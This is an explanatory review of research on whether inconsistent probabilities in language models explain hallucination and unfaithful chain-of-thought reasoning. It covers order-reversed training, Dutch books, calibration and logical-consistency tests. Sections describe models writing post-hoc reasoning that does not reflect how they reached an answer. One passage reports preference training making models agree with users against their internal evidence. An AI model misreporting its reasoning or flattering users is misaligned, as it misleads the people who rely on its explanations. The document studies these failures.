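# Probabilistic inconsistency, hallucination and unfaithful reasoning in language models

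## The claim and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly estimating what piece of text is likely to come next. Such programs sometimes output plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucination. Many also write out steps of reasoning before answering, and researchers call the reasoning unfaithful when those steps do not reflect what produced the answer, as sometimes happens. In May 2025, Luo, Xu, Ramscar and Love suggested that both failures may come partly from a more basic one, in which the probabilities a model assigns are not consistent with each other as the rules of probability require.

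The suspicion takes up very little of their paper, which is mainly a proof about the order in which a model processes a text, and training runs whose results depart from the proof. They mention unfaithful reasoning in the introduction. In the discussion they write that "deviations from proper probability distributions may contribute to thorny problems like hallucination", and also to unpredictable behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. They suggest that the deviations could help diagnose unexpected behaviour. But they write that the connection "requires further exploration" and report no test of it. The one outside task they gave their models, telling real neuroscience results from altered ones, measures neither hallucination nor the faithfulness of reasoning.

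### From next tokens to whole statements

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the model so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a very large body of text. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes two later stages, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses and then on human preferences between responses. Luo and colleagues trained their models on next-token prediction alone, so their results don't show how the later stages affect consistency.

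The probability of a whole text follows from the next-token probabilities by the chain rule:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". Suppose a text has two words. If the first word has probability 0.2, and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the text has probability 0.1. The calculation can also start with the second word. If that word has probability 0.4 in its position, and the first has probability 0.25 given the second, the product is again 0.1. The two products must be equal because they are both the probability of the same event. This property is called order invariance, which means that a sequence gets the same probability in whatever order the model processes it. The same should hold for a set of evidence whose order carries no meaning, such as three independent witness reports.

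The next-token probabilities of a single left-to-right model cannot violate the chain rule, because their products always form a proper distribution over texts of a given length. Inconsistency can appear only when there is a second way to obtain the same quantity. Luo and colleagues created one by training separate models on reversed and shuffled text. Another way is to put two related questions to one model and compare the answers. The suspicion needs an argument connecting these two kinds of comparison, because a disagreement between a forward-trained and a backward-trained model does not by itself show that either one contradicts itself about a fact.

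### Hallucination and faithful reasoning

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe hallucinations as confident, plausible falsehoods. When they asked three popular chatbots "What does PGGB stand for?", they got three different wrong expansions and no admission of ignorance. In an older sense, the word also covers plausible output that a supplied source does not support. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the source places the origin of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary places it in the mountain ranges.

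Huang and colleagues also count some self-contradiction as hallucination. In their example, a model works out that 2x = 8 and then concludes that x = 3. A test of the suspicion should exclude such cases, since they are inconsistencies by definition and would automatically produce a correlation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a cleaner definition for this purpose, in which a model hallucinates when it gives high probability to a claim that a verifier marks as false. This definition compares a probability with the world and does not involve any other probability from the same model.

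A chain of thought is the series of reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. In one problem from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 30% of a population own at least one television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model writes that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and picks that option. A direct answer is one that a model gives when it is instructed not to reason in writing first. On the set of algebra problems that includes this one, the model was right 28% of the time with direct answers and 43% of the time with a chain of thought.

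Reasoning is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that Lanham and colleagues take from Jacovi and Goldberg. Faithful reasoning need not be correct. A model that multiplies wrongly and then bases its answer on the wrong product has still reasoned faithfully. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as information flowing from the prompt through the written steps to the answer, whereas in unfaithful reasoning it can bypass those steps. Huang and colleagues use the term "faithfulness hallucination" differently, for output that departs from the user's input or contradicts itself.

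Post-hoc reasoning is the clearest case of such a shortcut, in which the written steps justify an answer that something else has already fixed. The steps still appear before the answer, but Lanham and colleagues warn that this order does not mean they caused it. They also distinguish post-hoc reasoning from unfaithful reasoning, because a justification written after the answer is fixed may happen to describe the process accurately. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes a prompt that warns models against writing something that does not represent their true reasoning and against leaving out something that causally affected the answer. A test that detects omissions may not detect steps that misrepresent the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness gave diverging results on the same data, so a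 claim that inconsistency explains unfaithful reasoning is incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

### One statement and two models

Suppose one of two towns, Ajax and Bex, must lie north of the other, and Ajax is in fact the northern one. We ask each of two models, in separate questions, whether Ajax is north of Bex and whether it is south of Bex, and record the probability of "yes" for each question. Model 1 assigns 0.1 to "north" and 0.9 to "south", while Model 2 assigns 0.8 to "north" and 0.4 to "south".

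Model 1 is probabilistically consistent, or coherent: the probabilities it gives to related events obey the rules of probability, here by adding up to one. Model 2 is inconsistent because its probabilities add up to 1.2, which we can tell without checking a map. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that puts the probability that some evidence supports a claim at 0.7, and the probability that it does not at 0.6. The paper also reports the same fault in Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. When exactly one of three labels could apply, Jev's probabilities for them added up to 1.14 on average.

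Someone who bets at inconsistent probabilities can be guaranteed to lose money. If a bettor accepts Model 2's numbers as fair prices, they would buy one ticket that pays 1 if Ajax is north and another that pays 1 if it is south. The two tickets cost 1.20 in total and pay 1 in total, so the bettor loses 0.20 whichever is true. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest profit an opponent could guarantee in this way, which they can compute without knowing the outcomes.

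The related questions can also be less closely connected. Suppose Model 2 gives a 0.5 probability that a certain travel guide is reliable, and gives "north" a probability of 0.9 if the guide is reliable and 0.5 if it is not. The law of total probability then requires 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 for "north", but the model gave 0.8 when asked directly. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven current models on questions of this form and measured the gap between the direct and calculated probabilities.

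Yet Model 2 is the better guide to the towns. A model's score is the sum of the squared distances of its two numbers from the truth, which is 1 for "north" and 0 for "south", and lower is better. Model 1 scores 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 and Model 2 scores 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Taking 0.1 off both of Model 2's numbers makes it consistent and lowers its score to 0.18. The same change would have lowered its score if Ajax had been south, from 1.00 to 0.98. Li and colleagues cite the general result that, under scoring rules of this sort, for any inconsistent forecast some consistent forecast scores better whatever the truth is. But the change improves Model 2's score by only 0.02, while the difference between the two models is 1.42. Inconsistency does not make Model 2 untrustworthy about Ajax and Bex, although Luo and colleagues' abstract describes probability distributions as "inconsistent and therefore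 untrustworthy".

A model is calibrated over a set of statements if, for each probability p, a fraction p of the statements it gives that probability are true. If Model 1 gives 0.9 to a hundred statements and ninety are true, it is calibrated at that level, even if "Ajax is south of Bex" is one of the ten false ones. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce a form of calibration, and that calibrated models will still generate falsehoods about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays.

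Calibration also does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a model is asked about a hundred pairs of towns, and the first town is north of the second in fifty pairs and south of it in the other fifty. When asked for the probability that the first town is north, the model always answers 0.5. When asked for the probability that it is south, the model answers 0.9 for fifty pairs, of which forty-five are south, and 0.1 for the rest, of which five are south. Both sets of answers are calibrated, but the two probabilities for each pair add up to 1.4 or 0.6 instead of 1.

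Sampling agreement is how often repeated samples from one prompt give the same answer. If Model 1's probabilities carry over to the open-ended question of which way Ajax lies from Bex, it will answer "south" in about nine of ten samples. A wrong answer that a model repeats in every sample is a self-consistent error. Wrong answers can also vary between samples. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong.

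Semantic entropy measures this spread after grouping answers that mean the same thing, so "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as one answer. It is about 0.47 bits for a 0.1 and 0.9 split, and about 1.58 bits for three equally frequent answers. Neither measure detects Model 2's fault. When sampled, the model answers "yes" to the "north" question about eight times in ten and to the "south" question about four times in ten, and no number of samples from one prompt alone would show that these rates conflict.

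The field's vocabulary obscures this. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that agreement between generated answers can stand in for confidence the "consistency hypothesis", but this kind of consistency has nothing to do with the rules of probability. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use "self-consistency" for calibration, agreement between factual claims, and faithful chains of thought, because they want one training objective to cover all three. That may be a sensible way to train a model, but it doesn't help in asking whether one of these properties causes another.

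Potash asked some questions in three wordings to split each model's gap into scatter that comes from the wording and a part that persists across wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 have the same average gap, 0.26 in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)). The persistent part is 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and the margin of error for GLM includes zero. Averaging over several answers would therefore remove much of GLM's gap but leave Gemini's in place.

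### What "explains" could mean

The claim that inconsistency explains hallucination or unfaithful reasoning could mean that inconsistency predicts them, causes them, or shares a cause with them. Luo and colleagues' wording allows all three readings. They mention a diagnostic, which only has to predict these failures, but their phrase "may contribute to" is a claim about causes. They also trace the deviations they found to biases in attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each earlier token gets. Such a bias could make a model's probabilities inconsistent and, separately, make the model miss the relevant sentence in a source.

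Prediction is the cheapest reading to check. One measures the inconsistency on each question and asks whether it is larger where the answer is wrong. The usual yardstick is the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random error above a random correct answer; 0.5 is guessing. Potash reports a relation of this kind, though in a different statistic. In every model he tested, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Where the gap exceeded 0.5 in log-odds, the error of the direct answer was 2.2 to 4.8 times its size where the gap was at most 0.1. (Model 2's gap between 0.8 and 0.7 is about 0.54.)

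Potash points out that part of this is arithmetic. The gap between two estimates can never exceed the sum of their errors, so a large gap guarantees that at least one of them is far from the truth, but it doesn't show which one. The inaccurate estimate was mostly the direct answer for Gemini and mostly the figure built up from its parts for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A small gap doesn't guarantee that either estimate is accurate, and this detector would pass Model 1 because it is perfectly consistent.

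To test a causal claim, researchers have to intervene to make a model more consistent without teaching it new facts, and then measure whether it hallucinates less. It also matters which way the probabilities move. Model 2 becomes consistent at 0.7 and 0.3, but also at 0.2 and 0.8, where it has adopted a falsehood. No increase in consistency can help Model 1.

If inconsistency and hallucination share a cause, they will occur together, but fixing the inconsistency alone will not reduce the hallucinations. The rarity of a fact is an obvious candidate. A model that has seen little about Ajax may give numbers that change with the question and may also output a wrong direction. We can test this by comparing questions about equally rare facts to see whether the failures still occur together, or by giving the model more text about the towns to see whether both become less common.

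Researchers therefore have to measure consistency first, then examine the rival causes, then test prediction, and only then test intervention. Unfaithful reasoning needs the same series of tests separately, because the rules of probability do not require a model's written steps to influence its answer. A model could give consistent probabilities throughout, settle on "south" before writing anything, and then write three sentences of geography to support that answer.

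## Testing whether a model's probabilities are consistent

Any test of consistency needs a second estimate to compare with the first. Researchers have obtained one by training models on reordered text, filling gaps in different orders, shuffling the evidence in a prompt, querying logically related facts, or comparing what a model writes with what it picks from a list. What a disagreement means depends on the method, and in some cases no single model has contradicted itself.

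### Reading the same text in different orders

*Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a model gives probability P to a text of n tokens, the perplexity is P^(−1/n). A model that gave every token in the text a probability of 1/10 would have a perplexity of 10, and one that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

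Their proof shows that perplexity does not depend on the order in which the chain rule takes the tokens. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the tokens of a text in any order. The logarithm of the perplexity is

log PP = −(1/n) × [log P(y₁) + log P(y₂ | y₁) + … + log P(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Each conditional probability is a ratio of joint probabilities. For example, P(y₂ | y₁) is P(y₁, y₂) divided by P(y₁), so its logarithm is log P(y₁, y₂) − log P(y₁). When we add the logarithms for all n tokens, each one cancels part of the next, leaving log P(y₁, …, yₙ). Dividing by −n gives −(1/n) × log P(y₁, …, yₙ), which depends only on the text's length and its total probability. Both are the same whatever order the tokens are predicted in.

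Suppose a forward-trained model gives the first word of a two-word text a probability of 0.6, and the second word 0.5 given the first. It then gives the whole text a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A backward-trained model gives the second word 0.4, and the first word 0.7 given the second, so it gives the same text a probability of 0.28. The perplexities are 1.83 and 1.89. Two models that had both learned the true distribution would agree, so at least one of these is wrong about this text.

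The comparison is valid only if both products give the probability of the same text, and Luo and colleagues argue that earlier studies did not meet this condition. Some left out the marker that opens a sequence. Without it, the forward product omits the probability of the first token and the backward product omits that of the last. Others retrained the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) on reversed text, so the two models received different tokens for the same text. Still others reversed the task instead of the tokens, for example by comparing multiplication with factorisation.

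To avoid these errors, Luo and colleagues used one tokenizer throughout and made every sequence start with an opening marker and fill the model's 1,024-token window. They trained 27 models on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design. The models came in three sizes (124, 355 and 774 million parameters) and three token orders (forward, backward and one fixed shuffle), with three random starting points for each combination.

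On 9,413 sequences held out of training, the perplexities of forward and backward models correlated at 0.995. The forward models did slightly better, and the gap grew with model size. Cohen's d, here the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the text-by-text differences, was 0.19 for the smallest models, 0.42 for the middle size and 0.67 for the largest. These values make the gap seem larger than it is, because the differences hardly vary when two models agree so closely. If the two sets of perplexities are about equally spread, a d of 0.67 is only about 0.07 standard deviations of perplexity itself.

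The random starting point also matters. Among the smallest models, two forward models that differed only in their starting point were further apart (d = 0.31) than a forward and a backward model. At the two larger sizes, the starting point made a difference of only 0.04 and 0.14, so the effect of direction is clear at those sizes.

The models trained on shuffled text had much higher perplexities than the forward and backward models, with d between 2.05 and 2.38. Luo and colleagues attribute this to differences in attention. The forward and backward models attended most to neighbouring tokens and to the most distant ones, while the shuffled models spread their attention more evenly in the early and middle layers. But they compared attention patterns without altering them, so the evidence that attention caused the higher perplexities is indirect.

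They also tested the models on BrainBench, a set of 200 published neuroscience abstracts, each paired with a version in which experts had altered the result. The abstract with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice. Direction had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.19), though with only 18 models the test could have missed a modest effect. They could not test the shuffled models because the abstracts do not always fill the context window. BrainBench, the only outside measure, therefore covers only the smaller of the two discrepancies.

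### What a gap between orders measures

A short derivation shows what these gaps mean. Let P be the true distribution of texts and Q the distribution that a model has learned from one token order. The expected log perplexity on texts drawn from P is

−(1/n) × Σ P(x) log Q(x)

Adding and subtracting log P(x) inside the sum splits this into two parts:

(1/n) × H(P) + (1/n) × KL(P ‖ Q)

H(P) is the entropy of the text, or how unpredictable it is even to a perfect model. It is the same in every order, because a fixed reordering neither adds nor removes information. KL(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from the truth and is zero only if the model has learned P exactly. When we subtract one model's expected log perplexity from the other's, the entropy cancels, and the gap is

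(1/n) × [KL(P ‖ Q_backward) − KL(P ‖ Q_forward)]

*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) proves the same identity for sequential predictors in general. A gap in average perplexity between orders is therefore a difference in learning error. The shuffled models have high perplexities because they learned the text less well. The test can also miss disagreement, because two models that are equally far from the truth in different directions have the same average perplexity.

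An autoregressive (left-to-right) model defines only one distribution over strings, so none of this involves one model contradicting itself. We could compute its backward probabilities by summing its forward probabilities over all possible beginnings of a text, and the backward product would match the forward one exactly. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this sum is infeasible for long texts, which is why they trained separate models. Their results show that separately trained models learn somewhat different distributions. Someone would have to train a backward counterpart to a deployed chatbot before using the gap as a warning sign.

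### Filling gaps in different orders

A model can give the same string two different probabilities if its training does not make its probabilities consistent. Masked language models, for example, learn to predict hidden words from the context on both sides, but nothing guarantees that their predictions come from one joint distribution. Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, give a toy example with two words, each either "y" or "n". A model could give a probability of 0.9 to "y" as the second word, and 0.9 to "y" as the first word given the second, which makes 0.81 for "y y". Starting from the first word, the same model could give 0.1 to "y" as the first word and 0.1 to "y" as the second word given the first, which makes 0.01.

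The test hides two neighbouring words and estimates their joint probability in two ways. One estimate multiplies the probability of the left word by the probability of the right word once the left is revealed, and the other starts with the right word. The discrepancy is the difference between the logarithms of the two products. The study tested seven masked models and eleven autoregressive ones (versions of Flan-T5 and Llama 2) on Wikipedia text and on news articles published after the models' training data ended. By the study's criterion, 16 of the 18 models were inconsistent on the news articles and all 18 were inconsistent on Wikipedia.

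The order in which a masked model fills in hidden words can also change its output. In one news sentence about a scientist's "former master's students and co-first … Pai", the hidden words were "authors James". RoBERTa's most probable completion was "year student" when it filled the left gap first and "president Ken" when it filled the right gap first.

But the criterion, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, checks only whether the discrepancies are symmetric around zero. A model whose first estimate was ten times too high for half the word pairs and ten times too low for the other half would pass. The masked models had median discrepancies close to zero but a wide spread, so the spread is more informative than the test result. With tens of thousands of word pairs for most models, the test can also reject a model for a tiny bias.

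The results for autoregressive models are harder to interpret because these models are not designed to fill gaps. Wagner and colleagues instructed them to supply one missing word, so the two orders involve different prompts, and a discrepancy may come from failure to follow the instruction. The chat versions of Llama 2 ranked the true words much lower than the other models did, even though they usually ended their answer after one word as instructed.

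Wagner and colleagues report that larger masked models are more consistent and larger autoregressive models are less consistent. The second claim is doubtful because they write in their discussion that discrepancies shrink with size in Flan-T5, the only family with a significant trend, but the regression in their appendix has a positive coefficient for that family. They also warn that a perfectly consistent model can still make inaccurate predictions, as Model 1 did about Ajax and Bex.

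### Shuffling the evidence

A user can also test consistency by changing the order of the evidence in a prompt. If a model must predict the next coin flip from the results of ten earlier flips, their order should not affect its prediction. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable. Some researchers think that models learn from examples in a prompt through something close to Bayesian updating, in which each observation revises the probabilities of the possible explanations. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same prediction for exchangeable data in any order.

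Such predictions must also satisfy a martingale condition, which requires the probability of heads on the next flip to equal the average of the probabilities the model would give after seeing that flip. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.6, then raises it to 0.7 for the following flip if it sees heads and lowers it to 0.5 if it sees tails. The average is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.62, not 0.6, so the condition fails.

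This model gives heads-then-tails a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 and tails-then-heads a probability of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The difference of 0.02 comes entirely from order. The probabilities of the four possible sequences still add up to one, so they are valid even though they depend on order. The test therefore reveals a fault only where order carries no meaning, which the experimenter has to establish separately.

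Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) introduced this perspective in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Chlon and colleagues accept, from this and related work, that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors in every order, but they argue that we should ask how much these failures reduce predictive accuracy. They measure this reduction by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what came next. They prove that the average excess loss over a Bayesian predictor consists of the excess loss of the prediction averaged over all orders and the extra loss from using a single order.

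Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 0.6, and a model gives 0.7 when it reads the evidence in one order and 0.5 in the other. The average over the two orders equals the Bayesian probability, so it contributes no extra loss. Using a single order adds about 0.03 bits of loss per prediction. A model can therefore be Bayesian on average, with very little extra loss, even though its probability changes by 20 percentage points depending on the arbitrary order of the evidence.

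Chlon and colleagues measured losses of this size. With 256 observations of a two-valued variable in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.020 bits per prediction against the Bayesian reference, after they mixed 1% uniform guessing into its probabilities. They also prove an upper bound on how much predictions can differ between orders of the observations for a given loss. For 0.020 bits, the bound allows a typical difference of about 0.17. Small losses mean that predictions are good on average, but they do not show that the probability in a particular answer is independent of order.

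Their experiments identify a source of the order effects more directly than the attention comparison of Luo and colleagues. They trained small models from scratch on random binary sequences. When the models had no information about token positions, their predictions varied across orders only by rounding error. Adding that information in any of four common ways increased the variance by a factor of at least 100 million.

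One experiment on Qwen2.5-7B restarted the position numbering at each example without changing the model's weights. The variance of its predictions across example orders fell about 21-fold, but the predictions did not improve, and log loss rose slightly from 0.616 to 0.636 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In a control task where the first example carried special meaning, the same change made the predictions vary more across orders and raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66.

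Order effects also accounted for few of the wrong answers on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Chlon and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B 1,200 questions with eight worked examples in 16 different orders. The prediction averaged over orders was wrong on 359 questions, and on 319 of these the model was wrong in every order they sampled. Results were more mixed on questions with supporting passages, where order ought not to matter and users expect answers to follow the sources. Averaging over orders reduced log loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a small order effect in one model doesn't mean the effect will be small in another.

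### The probability of a sentence and the probability that it is true

The tests so far concern the probability of text or of the next observation, but hallucination is about facts. A language model's probability for a sentence such as "Ajax is north of Bex" is the probability that a text contains those words at that point, not the probability that the sentence is true. Many sentences can state the same fact, and the probability is split between them. Semantic entropy deals with this part of the problem by grouping answers with the same meaning.

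Some of the difference remains after grouping, because what people write depends on more than what is true. People write both "a tomato is a vegetable" and "a tomato is not a vegetable", so an accurate model of text should give "vegetable" a moderate probability after both openings. It should give "bicycle" a low probability even after "a tomato is not a", because people rarely write that sentence, although it is true.

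The rules for strings can contradict the rules for statements. Every text that begins "Ajax is north of Bex or south of it" also begins "Ajax is north of Bex", so the longer opening cannot be more probable than the shorter one. But "north or south" is at least as likely to be true as "north" alone. Anyone who reads string probabilities as degrees of belief will therefore find violations of the rules for statements in a consistent model of text.

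Yes-or-no questions do not show whether a model's probabilities are consistent either. "Is Ajax north of Bex?" and "Is Ajax south of Bex?" are different strings, so the chain rule does not relate the probabilities of the answers that follow them. Model 2 gave "yes" a probability of 0.8 after the first question and 0.4 after the second. If people mostly ask a question when they already suspect that the answer is yes, "yes" might follow the "north" question 80% of the time in the training text and the "south" question 40% of the time. Model 2 would then be a perfect model of that text.

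This weakens the link that Luo and colleagues suspect. The deviations they report are failures to learn the distribution of text. A model that learned this distribution perfectly could still be inconsistent about facts, and it would still reproduce common falsehoods as often as people write them. Users take a chatbot's answers as claims about the world, so the probability rules for statements are the right standard for studying hallucination. But anyone who tests a model against those rules has to justify converting token probabilities into probabilities that a statement is true.

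### Comparing logically related statements

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) attempts this conversion with a method called MODELLOG. The method starts from the event that a certain word is an acceptable completion of a certain opening. The word's raw token probability is lower than the probability of this event, because all the acceptable words share the probability for that position. MODELLOG therefore multiplies the word's odds by roughly the number of plausible alternatives, which it estimates from the entropy of the most probable tokens.

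In their example, a small model gives "airplane" a raw probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" and about 0.00003 after "A computer is an". With 53 and 61 plausible alternatives, the formula turns these into about 0.23 and 0.002. (The paper prints 0.58 for the first, which does not follow from its formula.)

The next step is to write the relation that should hold as a logical formula F, and to calculate the probability P(F) that it holds if the events are independent. Some formulas are easy to satisfy by luck, so the score compares P(F) with P₀(F), the value when every event has a probability of 0.5:

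ρ = (P(F) − P₀(F)) / (1 − P₀(F))

A score of 1 means the relation certainly holds, a score of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative score is worse than chance. Richardson and colleagues also report the percentage of examples that score above zero.

PROBCT is a set of tests built from two databases of facts. It was run on twelve pretrained models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of examples above chance for the smallest and largest model in each family.

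| Relation | Gemma 3, 270M and 12B | Llama 3, 1B and 8B | Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| If a retriever is a dog and every dog is a mammal, a retriever is a mammal | 81.0, 40.4 | 52.7, 35.2 | 76.4, 56.4 |
| If a retriever is a dog, it is a mammal | 79.7, 45.2 | 68.7, 50.0 | 82.8, 64.1 |
| Exactly one of a statement and its negation holds | 18.5, 19.2 | 23.1, 22.7 | 17.2, 20.9 |
| Exactly one of two incompatible kinds applies | 48.7, 54.7 | 64.0, 60.0 | 58.2, 65.9 |
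| Exactly one of two places is right | 18.5, 23.8 | 31.5, 16.1 | 9.1, 12.6 |

The low scores on negation do not by themselves show gross inconsistency, because the score does not measure whether a model's probabilities follow the rules of probability. If a statement has probability a and its negation b, the formula simplifies to ρ = −(2a − 1)(2b − 1). This is positive whenever one of the two is above 0.5 and the other below it, whether or not they add up to one. A coherent 0.7 and 0.3 scores only 0.16, and a coherent 0.5 and 0.5 scores zero, which counts as a failure, while an incoherent 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.32. The score rises with confidence as well as consistency because it treats a statement and its negation as independent events, an assumption that Richardson and colleagues describe as a deliberate simplification.

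The negation result does show that in about four out of five pairs, the models did not put the completion above 0.5 in one context and below it in the other. The models tend to accept a word such as "dog" in both contexts or in neither. This insensitivity to "not" persisted under all three ways of adjusting the probabilities that the researchers tried. The result on places is less secure, since for the largest Gemma model it was 24% with the standard adjustment, 44% with a second and 59% with a third.

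Scores on the first two relations decline with model size partly because the scoring can penalize a model for favoring a more specific correct answer. One item begins "Ctenocephalides felis is a type of", and the rule is that if "flea" is acceptable, "insect" must be too. The largest Gemma model gave "flea" a probability of 0.83 and "insect" 0.03, for a score of about −2.2. The smallest gave them 0.07 and 0.78 and scored 0.94. The small model scored well largely because an implication holds automatically when its first part is false, and it gave the correct answer "flea" almost no probability. The large model gave "flea" a high probability, which left little for "insect".

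A simpler comparison avoids the independence assumption. Every flea is an insect, so "insect" should never be less probable than "flea". In the Gemma family, the broader term had the higher probability in 65% of such pairs for the smallest model and only 30% for the largest. But the two words still compete for one place in the sentence, and the adjustment evidently does not correct for this. Richardson and colleagues warn against taking the trend as evidence that larger models reason worse. It may only show that larger models complete sentences with more specific words.

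### Comparing what a model writes with what it picks

*Implicit Probabilistic Reasoning Does Not Reflect Explicit Answers in Large Language Models* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways a model can use the same information. In one, the model answers a multiple-choice question about a probability. In the other, it continues a text that stops just before an outcome, and the researchers record the probability of each possible next word. The test needs open-weight models because it reads next-token probabilities directly. The current version of the study covers ten, with between 14 and 235 billion parameters.

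Their main example concerns Sam, a hospital worker. The prompt gives the rates of burnout, anxiety and depression among staff on surgical wards and elsewhere, and states that 18% of staff work on surgical wards. From these figures, Sam's probability of burnout is 0.18 × 8% + 0.82 × 16% = 14.6%, and his probability of anxiety is 10.5%. When asked to choose the probability of anxiety from five options, Llama 3.3 70B assigned a probability of 99.96% to the correct one, 11%. When asked to complete a sentence about the condition Sam was most likely to have, it assigned 99.08% to "anxiety". It then calculated both figures correctly but still concluded that anxiety was more likely.

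The same pattern appeared in simpler scenarios. Most models handled a single set of coin flips well in both text completions and multiple-choice answers. Once the text mentioned an earlier set, their completions favoured the most likely outcome much less often, while most models' multiple-choice answers stayed accurate. With a fair die, Llama 3.3 70B spread its probability almost evenly over the six faces on the first roll. After the text reported one roll, its probabilities for the second shifted towards or away from the earlier result, although the two rolls were independent.

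A model may assign probability to continuations that the researchers did not count, such as "five" instead of "5". Mondal and colleagues measured this uncounted probability. It was at most 0.02 in the dice scenarios but averaged 0.25 for one Mistral model in the medical scenarios, because that model tended to put the diagnosis in bold type.

The difference between text and truth also affects this test. Rolls of a die are independent, but people who write about dice do not choose their numbers at random, and a writer who mentions a second roll may well avoid repeating the first. A model could predict such writing accurately and still not give each face a probability of one-sixth. This does not excuse the error in Sam's case, where the prompt contains the figures and the completed sentence is false.

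Even there, the two answers do not strictly conflict, because the multiple-choice question was about the probability of anxiety and the sentence was about the most likely condition. A model can answer the first correctly without comparing anxiety with burnout. A stricter test would be to ask the model which condition is most likely, once with a list of options and once without. If the model picked burnout from the list but wrote "anxiety" without it, the answers would contradict each other whatever the hospital's figures were.

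## What surveys and theory give as the causes of hallucination

In the survey of hallucination that Luo and colleagues cite, Huang and colleagues trace it to the training data, the training process and inference, when the finished model produces text. They do not name inconsistent probabilities as a cause.

Some falsehoods come from the training data. If the text often repeats that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb, the model will repeat it, although Edison only improved the design. Other facts are too rare for the model to memorise. In one of the survey's examples, a model attributes the disease phenylketonuria to a mutation in the hemoglobin gene, when the real cause is mutations in the PAH gene. Later training can make hallucination worse. Huang and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and others in which models hallucinated more as they learned new facts from instruction examples.

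The training process can also cause hallucination. During pretraining a model continues text that people wrote, but in use it continues its own output, so one wrong token can lead to more. Huang and colleagues call this difference between training and use an "inconsistency", a sense of the word unrelated to the rules of probability. Training on human preferences can also teach a model to agree with the user, even when its internal activations indicate that the user is wrong.

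Raising the sampling temperature, a setting used at inference, brings the probabilities of the possible next tokens closer together. Doubling the temperature turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25. If the less probable answer is false, the model gives that false answer two and a half times as often as before.

The reversal curse is the item on the list closest to the suspicion. A model with this flaw can answer a question phrased as "A is B" but fails on "B is A". If it gives one of these statements a high probability of being true and the other a low one, it contradicts itself about a single fact. Huang and colleagues class this as a failure of reasoning and don't discuss it in terms of probability. They also list the softmax bottleneck, in which a model's final layer cannot express every possible distribution over next tokens. This limit makes the model's probabilities inaccurate,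 but they still add up to one.

Huang and colleagues also list attention among the causes of hallucination. They write that it can spread too thinly over a long text, or settle on nearby words and neglect the source, and that the model may then depart from what the source says. Luo and colleagues trace their order effects to attention, so it could be a shared cause of inconsistency and hallucination.

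A more recent paper, *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), gives a shorter list. It mainly presents a questionnaire for users, but first sorts explanations of hallucination into statistical, computability and alignment accounts. Inconsistent probabilities are not among them. The computability account comes from *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), which defines hallucination as inconsistency between a model and a function that returns the true answers, and proves that no language model can avoid this on every input. A model can be inconsistent in this sense even if its outputs are fully consistent with one another.

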